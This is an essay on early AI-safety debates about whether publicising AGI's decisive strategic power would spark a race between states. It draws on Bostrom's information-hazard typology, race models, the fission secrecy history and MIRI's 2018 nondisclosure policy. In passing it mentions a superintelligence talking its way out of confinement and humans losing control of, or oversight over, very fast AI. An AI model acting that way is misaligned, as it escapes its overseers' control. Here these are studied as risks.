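# Information-hazard caution about AGI's strategic power in early AI safety thinking

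## Information hazards, and which kind AGI's strategic power would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Some early writers on the risks of AI thought that the first state to have one might gain enough power to dominate all the others. If they were right, spreading the idea may itself be risky, because if a government came to believe it, that government and its rivals would each want to get AGI first and would have a reason to skimp on safety.

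### Bostrom's typology

The terms usually used to discuss this question come from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University until it closed in 2024. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". An earlier draft of the paper (Bostrom, 2009) gives the same definition.

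He sorts hazards both by the form in which information travels and by the harm it does. Four of his categories bear on AGI:

- Data hazard: specific data create the risk. His examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
- Idea hazard: a general idea creates the risk, without any detailed specification. The thought of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Merely demonstrating that something is possible can also encourage others to attempt it.
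- Attention hazard: drawing attention to an especially potent idea or fact raises the risk, even though it is already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to search through, and a public debate about defending against viral attacks may tell him where to look.
- Enemy hazard: information makes an enemy, or a potential enemy, stronger and so more of a threat. National security is the standard setting. Spies obtain the blueprints of a new weapon, or the enemy watches new tactics and copies them.

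The categories overlap. A stolen blueprint is both a data hazard and an enemy hazard, because "data" describes the form of the information and "enemy" describes the kind of harm.

Bostrom meant the paper as a catalogue. It does not try to determine how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, and he says anyone drawing policy conclusions would have to address those questions. He thinks the best response in many cases is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. He warns that "clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire", because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. Milder options include doing less to discover or spread a certain kind of information. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not settle whether to keep it secret.

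One of Bostrom's examples comes fairly close to the case of AGI. A country with a large lead in military technology and no serious threat to face may not become safer by doing more weapons research, because its discoveries leak. They may leak faster as the gap widens, so that perhaps no country can stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy. If the leader then fields a new generation every five years instead of every ten, its lead is still one generation, and both sides reach the more destructive weapons in half the time. The leader may also reach a point where a weapon can hardly be improved any further (Bostrom suggests the hydrogen bomb, as a deterrent), and the follower then catches up. The leader therefore does best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

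This advice assumes that finishing first brings only a temporary advantage, so Bostrom's leader can go slowly. If finishing first brought permanent control, patience would look much less attractive.

Bostrom does not apply the example to AGI, or say that drawing governments' attention to AGI's strategic power would be an attention hazard. The paper's "artificial intelligence hazard" category covers danger from the AI itself due to the program's cognitive sophistication, as when a superintelligence talks its way out of confinement. Elsewhere he lists AI among the "development hazards", which arise from progress in a field regardless of who is competing with whom. In his nearest case, one government builds a surveillance database on its citizens, and a more pernicious government elsewhere finds it an inspiring precedent for its own. He refers the reader there to both idea hazard and attention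 hazard. This case could easily be extended to AGI, but the paper does not do so.

### Four things to keep quiet about

A few years later, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave the claim about AGI's power a name, "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, the policy researcher Miles Brundage summarised the argument that a single AI project might get so far ahead of the others that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals were.

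Brundage also reported doubts that AGI would confer decisive power. The economist Robin Hanson held that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many separate mental tasks. On this view, there is no single place to improve it, and no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so if Hanson is right, the claim that AGI confers decisive power does not qualify. A false belief in such power could still start a race, but the remedy would be to correct the belief, which silence would not do.

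People who talk of keeping quiet about AGI may mean different things. Some mean withholding capabilities insights, the technical ideas that help people build more powerful AI. Working code would be a data hazard, and a general method that a good laboratory could develop would be an idea hazard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, was concerned about such insights when it adopted a policy of secrecy in 2018.

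An estimate of when AGI will arrive is mainly an attention hazard. It doesn't explain how to build AGI, but it gives readers with money and staff a reason to work now on an idea already in print. It becomes partly an idea hazard if the forecaster's confidence comes from unpublished results, because others can then guess from the date that something has worked.

News of who is ahead, such as a rival's budget or latest result, is more specific and quickly goes out of date. It is a data hazard in form but an enemy hazard in effect, because it can prompt a lagging state to spend more. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg describe how, during the Second World War, secret reports of British and American work on a fission weapon led the Kremlin to take a greater interest in its own nuclear scientists.

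The claim that AGI confers decisive power gives people a motive to build it, but does not help them do so. It is an idea hazard for an official who has never had the thought, and an attention hazard when a briefing repeats it to an official who could already have read it. Since 2014, anyone could have read it in a book that Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended, so silence could at most keep the idea from becoming prominent. For any one government, the claim is also an enemy hazard, because a rival who hears it may grow stronger. A race that leaves every side worse off does not fit well into Bostrom's list of harms, because an enemy hazard threatens one side in particular and a development hazard does not depend on rivalry.

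Given these distinctions, a researcher can without contradiction publish work on the political effects of AGI while keeping every algorithm secret, and another can publish algorithms while withholding work on the political effects.

### The unilateralist's curse

Everyone who has an idea must also cooperate to keep it quiet. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why this is hard even among people who want the common good. When any one of them can act alone, the one most optimistic about an act decides whether it happens, so harmful acts happen too often.

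Suppose that several researchers are each wondering whether to brief a government about AGI. Each will do it only if they judge that it would do good. In fact it would do harm, but their judgements contain random errors, and the harm is as large as one standard deviation of those errors. With errors that follow a normal curve, a single researcher then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. If *p* is that chance and *N* researchers decide independently, the chance that at least one of them speaks is

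1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

This comes to about 50% for four researchers, 82% for ten and 97% for twenty. None of them needs to be selfish or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They might imagine a vote among everyone able to take the step, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where the act is as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should act only if their estimate of its value exceeds one standard deviation, instead of zero. Talking it over would be simpler, but Bostrom and colleagues note that disclosure may itself be the disputed act, and one cannot consult people about an idea without telling them the idea.

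The same arithmetic can work against a warning. If a letter to a government needs every signature, the group member most pessimistic about the letter can block it. The figures also assume independent errors, which is doubtful in a small field whose members read the same essays. If the researchers all made the same mistake, the chance that one of them speaks would stay at 16% regardless of how many there were.

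Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who defied their contemporaries, and it is not clear that history would have gone better if they had conformed. They answer that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They add that in societies too deferential to authority, the curse may have pushed the amount of independent action closer to the right level. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a later reply, takes up the concession about mavericks.

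### The case of nuclear fission

Physicists faced most of these choices in 1939. Weart's history *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes what they did, drawing on letters, cables and interviews. The central figure is Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933 and had urged colleagues in 1935 to be discreet about them. In January 1939 he learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If the splitting released more neutrons, the reaction might sustain itself, and perhaps explode. Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" when Szilard approached him at Columbia University about keeping the work secret.

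Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who did not answer and in March published the finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had just agreed to delay its own papers when it heard the news. Szilard and his friends still cabled colleagues in France and Britain at the end of March to propose a wider pact, and leading British physicists promised their support. Joliot declined. He believed in open science, he doubted that everyone would comply, and a muddled press release had given him the impression that the Americans had already let the secret out. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart holds that this paper set off official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. Although the paper contained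 a number, it acted as an idea hazard because readers learned from it that a chain reaction might be feasible.

One refusal had undone the pact, as the unilateralist's curse predicts, but even unanimous silence might not have lasted. For Britain alone, the accounts give several triggers for interest in a bomb. Weart writes that the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government after reading the French paper. Bostrom and colleagues credit Joseph Rotblat, who kept his discovery to himself until war broke out and then confided in colleagues. The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), points to a 1940 memorandum in which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls showed that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. With so many people pursuing the same idea, no one person's discretion could have caused much delay.

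Secrecy worked better when it covered technical details. In 1940 Fermi, under protest, withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard for MIRI as a possible precedent for AI, was more reserved. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she thought Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have mattered little because the project was far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

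Szilard made an exception to secrecy for the American government. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. The letter prompted Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium, but according to MIRI, Grace found that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work. She therefore disagrees with the familiar account, which Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats, that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Weart also describes the committee as all but inactive. When Szilard pressed it about secrecy in April 1940, the only response was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves. According to Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Roosevelt gave the go-ahead in October 1941, after his adviser Vannevar Bush briefed him on the British MAUD report,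 which estimated that a bomb would need about twenty-five pounds of uranium and take two or three years. A general warning about a powerful weapon, even one signed by Einstein, seems to have influenced the government less than an estimate of what building it would require.

The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. The secrecy had backfired in the way Bostrom warns of, though the effect is uncertain. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books in 1995, wrote that it is not clear the letter alone would have made a difference, since Soviet spies had also obtained the MAUD report.

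Even the stolen report had little effect at first. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that it reached Moscow in October 1941 and that nobody acted on it, because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. He ordered a crash programme only after the Americans had shown the world at Hiroshima that the bomb worked. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people.

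## The argument that warning governments would start a race

In 1939, physicists worried that publishing a measurement would prompt governments to start work on a bomb. The corresponding worry about AGI is about publicizing how much the winner of a race would gain. Brian Tomasik briefly described this worry in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, last revised 2016). A friend had told him that if the idea of an AI arms race became too widely known, governments might take it seriously and start racing earlier, which would leave less time to prepare and to work out how to make AI safe.

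Spelled out, the friend's objection needs six premises:

1. AGI would give its first owner decisive power.
2. States do not yet act on this possibility.
3. What advocates say about it could change that.
4. States that believed it would race for AGI and would not restrain themselves.
5. An earlier or fiercer race would mean less safety.
6. Early awareness would bring no benefit large enough to offset the loss.

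If all six premises hold, people who expect AGI to be decisive should not try to convince governments of this. Someone could favor silence without being certain of any of the premises, because the harm could be very large. Tomasik took the objection seriously, but his "gut feeling" was that talking about arms races was not too risky.

### Decisive power

Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute (MIRI's earlier name), made much of the case for the first premise. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) addressed a dispute about whether regulation could slow AI down. Sceptics expected competition between jurisdictions to defeat regulation, and some pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman asked how AI differs from nuclear weapons, and he developed the answer in an extended abstract with Stuart Armstrong.

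Shulman and Armstrong worry mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems capable of AI research design better successors and technical progress of every kind speeds up. They expect less of an advantage from AI on the battlefield, since a state with slightly worse drones can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack. A state might gain sole access to AI systems that can do AI research for a few months or years, which would leave its rivals many generations behind in technology. If research ran a hundred times faster, for example, a six-month lead would be worth fifty years of ordinary progress. The leader in Bostrom's example of weapons research could never get more than about one generation ahead, but a much wider gap might allow a state to disarm a nuclear rival safely.

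Leads of this length have happened before. The first five nuclear powers held their initial bomb tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American project and Britain had taken part in it.

Robin Hanson's doubt that one project could get so far ahead of the rest of the world applies here. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leap in capability must be extremely rapid, because otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene before the leader finished, and it must undermine nuclear deterrence. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, discuss how AI might undermine deterrence by locating all of an adversary's weapons so that one strike could destroy them, disabling the networks that command them, or improving missile defence.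 Experts disagree about how likely this is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all, or mainly make destructive capabilities available to more actors.

### Whether governments needed telling

When Tomasik wrote, it was plausible that states were not acting on the idea. Most AI research appeared to be public, which would be odd if governments regarded it as the key to world power. Even in 2017, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as regularly presenting their latest work at conferences.

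Apparent government inaction is weak evidence of ignorance, though. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, already funded a lot of public AI research, and Tomasik allowed that the US military might secretly be ahead of the companies. Any such ignorance was also bound to end eventually. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes US and Chinese policy as having tended toward acceleration.

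Tomasik doubted that advocates' warnings would determine whether a race began, because governments and even cinema audiences were already familiar with the idea of super-powerful AI. He thought a warning would be at most an attention hazard. The history of the atomic bomb gives his view some support, since Einstein's letter influenced Roosevelt's government less than a later estimate of what a bomb would require.

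Sputnik is a similar case. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the United States knew of the Soviet satellite programme before October 1957 but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. He changed course only after the launch demonstrated what the programme could do, and an American satellite reached orbit four months later.

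On the other side, MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* reports an argument by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) that the "US–China race to AGI" is largely a story promoted in the West. He thinks the story may become self-fulfilling by making it seem legitimate to cut corners on safety. If he is right, how people talk about AGI matters a good deal. But many people had repeated this story for years to governments already interested in AI, so his example is better evidence that talk can intensify a race than that a few researchers could have started one.

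### Whether informed states would race

A footnote in *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), gives one of the few early reports of how a military audience reacted. Chalmers had discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. Someone asked whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of AI because of the risks. The consensus was that they would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race "once the potential consequences of an intelligence explosion are registered". On this reasoning, superhuman AI built by the United States would be risky for the US government, but far riskier if China built it.

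Tomasik quotes the footnote right after his friend's objection, and it supports the fourth premise, because the people Chalmers spoke to had heard about the danger as well as the power and still expected their country to go ahead. But it is only an anecdote. Chalmers does not say how many people were in the room, and cadets do not set policy. He also does not suggest keeping quiet.

Shulman and Armstrong explain why states might behave this way. An AI disaster would threaten everyone, but the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner, so each state has a reason to take more risk than is good for the world. The states that thought the risk was lowest, or took it least seriously, would be more likely to take the lead. A treaty would also be hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and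 computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout each country. A state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might also be able to withstand any later punishment.

The same abstract contains the reply that nuclear deterrence is fairly stable, so one more nuclear power is not an overwhelming threat to the others, whereas an intelligence explosion would put every state at risk of an accident or of domination by the winner. Every state therefore has more to gain from an agreement. States have also shown restraint under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Argentina and Brazil are technically able to build nuclear weapons but are unwilling to risk a race. They say it helps that everyone can see how far ahead the nuclear powers are. States that each thought they could win the race to AGI would lack that reason to hold back.

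### Why a race might reduce safety

Safety work could make a team fall behind in a race. Shulman and Armstrong point out that giving AI systems more computing power would let them work at superhuman speed or in very large numbers. This would speed up progress, but people could no longer supervise the work in detail.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

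Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team receives 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing its own safety level.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the top team leads the second by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by dropping below *s* − *Δ*, so its expected payoff from overtaking is just under *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

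*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *Δ*, or equivalently *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

The paper's result is that the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller, because it wants as much safety as it can have without losing its lead.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team's expected payoff would be almost 0.4 from overtaking but only 0.3 from holding back, so it would overtake. At an enmity of 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.2. A lead of 0.5 over a rival with an enmity of 0.5 allows complete safety.

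Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others. In one, teams know only their own capability. In the other, they do not know even that, which the paper calls close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk if *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Risk if *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
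|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | *Δ*/*e* | 42% | 67% |

It is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the setting. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close. The paper calls the harm from extra knowledge an information hazard.

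The hazard in this model differs from the one Tomasik's friend had in mind. The model varies what teams know about each other's capability, but all of them know from the start how great the prize is, so it does not show what happens when an unaware state learns of the prize. It also does not represent calendar time, so it cannot show what is lost by starting a race ten years early.

One can extend the model to cover a warning, but whether the warning raises the risk depends on how one represents it. A newly aware state might enter as an extra competitor. In the table's first setting, a third team raises the risk from 42% to 53% when capabilities are public. Or the warning might persuade a state already in the race that losing means subjugation, which would act like a rise in enmity. With a lead of 0.2, an increase in *e* from 0.25 to 1 cuts the leader's safety level from 0.8 to 0.2. But an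 alarmed government might also take over its private laboratories, which would leave fewer competitors. Tomasik thought a race between governments could easily be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to coordinate.

In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom worries most that sharing code and scientific results would tighten the competition, because they let laggards catch up. In a close race, a leader could lose its place to a less careful team if it needed six more months to install a control mechanism, or if its safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. He considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals.

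Of his categories, openness about capabilities and expected progress is the closest to the present question, and he finds its effects mixed. It would help societies prepare and make it easier for governments to nationalise leading projects, but he cites the 2013 model as a reason to think it could worsen a race. None of his categories quite fits a claim about AGI's strategic power, because such a claim supplies only a motive.

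Emery-Xu and colleagues question how general the information hazard is. In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. They add luck, so that for two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂ the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* is the race's "decisiveness". With a lead of 0.1 in score, a state wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1 and about 65% if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches *Δ*/*e*, as before. (Decisiveness in this sense measures how reliably a small lead wins the race, and should not be confused with the decisive power that winning might bring.)

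They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In one example with high enmity, the threshold is *m* = 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented some of that build-up. This is a reason to correct false rumours about a rival's progress, but this model, too, assumes that every state already knows what winning is worth.

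A fiercer race does not always reduce safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technologies, finds that when hostility is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. Tomasik adds that rivals who stop sharing safety research would presumably also stop sharing capabilities insights, which would slow them down. He is unsure of the net effect.

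### What early awareness could achieve

Even if a warning made a race more likely, it might also make an agreement possible. Most of Tomasik's remaining reasons for speaking concern this benefit. Governments cannot design inspections or restrictions for a technology they know nothing about. If they consider it decades in advance, they can try negotiating without losing much ground, and they are less likely to panic. An explicit account of the race is also more persuasive than a general appeal for countries to get along. His last reason is that experts on military arms races seldom worry about discussing them in public, though he concedes that those who do worry may be keeping quiet.

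He also suggested that if talking about AI arms races proved too dangerous, people could promote international cooperation on other grounds without mentioning AI. He cited the unilateralist's curse as a reason for care, but thought one mistaken disclosure was unlikely to be disastrous because the material was already public.

Nuclear weapons offer evidence on both sides. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) lists what governments developed in response to them: arms-control treaties with verification, early-warning systems, export controls, and a large body of strategic analysis. Governments unaware of the bomb could not have developed any of this. Yet most of it came after an arms race had begun, and Tomasik himself quotes Ted Greenwood's 1986 conclusion that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from pursuing a technological change that it both wanted and could achieve.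 But Tomasik also cites successful bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers.

The sixth premise is therefore hard to defend as a general rule. It is more plausible when a warning comes late, after states already have projects to protect, than when it comes decades early. But officials have little reason to act on an early warning.

### Awareness as a reason not to race

Katzke and Futerman challenge the fourth premise. They write about artificial superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, because the case for a decisive advantage is clearest there. They grant to those who want the United States to race that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and that states are rational and know this. They agree with Tomasik's friend that a state would have no motive to race without this knowledge, but argue that a state that has it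 should see that racing is self-defeating.

If AGI is decisive, a nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose has a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the work is finished. The leader may also lose its lead if spies can steal the work. A system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if control failed. The rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to develop controls. Even with perfect control, the few people in charge of the system would hold the same power over their fellow citizens.

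They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Read so as to fit this description, their illustrative payoffs are 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when

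10*p* ≥ 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is at least 1/9, or about 11%. Verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

The weak point is the payoff of 2. A government that expected to control superintelligence and use it safely might value winning alone at more than 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a self-interested state would build superintelligence. The United States puts the risk of losing control at 10%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally catastrophic, it will choose to build superintelligence.

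Their argument therefore works only if governments believe in the dangers as firmly as in the power, and think their rivals do too. The officers and cadets at West Point had considered both, and the prospect that a foreign country would build AGI first decided the question for them.

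## Who held the view, and what MIRI's secrecy was for

Few documents show anyone keeping quiet about AGI's strategic power for fear of starting a race between states. This may be because people who thought the idea too dangerous to spread were unlikely to publish essays about it. But there would be just as few documents if almost nobody had held this view, so the lack of documents is not evidence that people held it.

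### Direct evidence

In 2013 Tomasik posted his essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many early writers on AI risk exchanged ideas. In it he questioned whether people should discuss AI arms races at all, and one reader asked whether he had really just raised that question in public. Someone replied that a forum post was not a concerted effort to reach government circles. Tomasik said he had asked about publishing in two private conversations beforehand, and the general consensus was to share the essay on LessWrong. He was unsure whether it would be bad for governments to learn of the idea, since they might curb "Wild West development scenarios", but he wanted "careful consensus" before anyone set out to tell them.

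A few people evidently took the worry seriously in 2013, but their caution was mild, since Tomasik put the essay on a public website where any official could read it.

Some years later Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, reported hearing of a fair amount of private discussion about AGI strategy and governance. Some of it was private only because papers and books take time to write, but people withheld some because they worried about information hazards and the unilateralist's curse. Dai then read a small sample of the private documents and thought it at least somewhat representative. The documents treated a "race to the bottom" on safety as the main problem.

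Dai does not say which information people considered hazardous. It could have been the claim about AGI's strategic power, or equally a forecast, a technical idea or a detail about a particular company. Dai's report therefore shows that governance researchers withheld work because of information hazards and that they were thinking about races, but not that they withheld the work to avoid starting one.

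It does show a drawback of keeping such work private. The documents all seemed to rest on the assumption that a reasonable investment in safety would produce an AGI that was both safe and competitive. Technical researchers were by then discussing whether any feasible investment would be enough, and whether the world might have to slow or stop the development of AI. Few of these researchers had seen the documents, so few could challenge the assumption. Dai proposed another private forum as a remedy, but the reason for privacy was different. Researchers might be franker there about the chance that their own organisation's approach would fail.

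The plainest description of the view comes from a critic, the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. Her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" describes conversations about AI risk from the previous few years. People feared that "Others (DeepMind, China, whoever)" would soon develop AGI without making it safe. They concluded that they had to develop it first, and that they should discuss strategy in private so that the others would not "get the wrong ideas". Taylor thought these claims rested on scary stories and little evidence. Her account is hostile, names nobody and does not separate companies from countries. Still, the people she describes wanted to keep strategy private as well as algorithms, and they said this was because of how their rivals might react.

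### MIRI's policy of 2018

MIRI documented its own secrecy much more fully. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, wrote the announcement with several colleagues and called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Computer scientists normally post their papers publicly, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings.

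The policy covered most of MIRI's research, including a new programme whose technical details Soares did not expect to distribute soon. MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", which meant finding concepts clear enough for people to think about AI and its safety without talking nonsense. In the new programme, researchers wrote software to test their intuitions. One goal was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training AI systems by making many small corrections. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but easier to understand and control.

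Such a method might also help people who simply wanted more powerful AI. Soares explained the problem with two analogies. The first is interval arithmetic, a way to track rounding errors in a computer. Each operation takes a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number and returns bounds on the answer, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. This guards against unexpectedly large errors but does not make calculations faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like interval arithmetic, they would make AI safer without making it more capable, and MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

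The second analogy is probability theory. It cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Yet it was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. A discovery of this kind might lead to more powerful AI five or ten years later. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make, so he favoured delaying publication, perhaps for a very long time.

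This concern matters less if AGI is close, because a new theory would not have time to change how people build it. MIRI's staff disagreed about how long AGI would take, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

His other reasons were about doing research quickly. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction, and explaining unfinished ideas took time. He also doubted that outsiders would gain much from those ideas. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which contained hundreds of pages of observations about electricity and magnetism. Most scientists could safely ignore the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense them into a few equations.

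Worry about publication also made it harder to think. Soares said that he and many other MIRI researchers flinched away from an idea when they had not yet worked out whether it might help someone build more powerful AI. MIRI tried retreats and dedicated rooms where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a long approval process. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and leave the question of its dangers until they wanted to release it more widely. Soares saw a benefit in this even if the fears turned out to be silly. The evidence is the researchers' own impressions, and he does not compare the results of open and closed work.

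He expected the costs to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers.
- Researchers elsewhere would lose the benefit of its insights as they emerged.
- MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and outside scholars.
- Donors would have less work by which to judge it.
- Keeping secrets would bring social costs and administrative work.

MIRI planned to offset some of the damage its secrecy did to recruitment. Soares was not very worried about slowing down researchers elsewhere, but he expected the policy's other drawbacks to be felt in full. He acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited to share a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to duplicate it. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018, however, it needed money less urgently and no longer thought outreach was what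 it did best.

Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that it was useful for one organisation to take this step, if only to show others what happened. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

The policy allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, agreed with the institute that his research would be public by default. He thought it was important to collaborate with other safety researchers and the wider machine learning field, though he would still review each result for possible harm. One reply to his announcement described the policy as a way to protect researchers from pressure to publish too early. On this account, a project should be made public without any bureaucracy if everyone working on it thought it obviously should be. Another reply warned against accepting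 secrets lightly, because people who hold them may be unable to explain the true reasons for their beliefs and may find it too much trouble to talk to outsiders at all.

Soares worried about capabilities insights. None of his reasons concerns a race between states, and his argument would be the same if every AI developer were a private company in a single country. He called well-targeted outreach highly valuable and did not object to drawing attention to AI risk, but he left that work to others, who were already doing a great deal of it. He also wrote approvingly that a fourteen-year-old could now learn the main ideas from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which coined the term "decisive strategic advantage".

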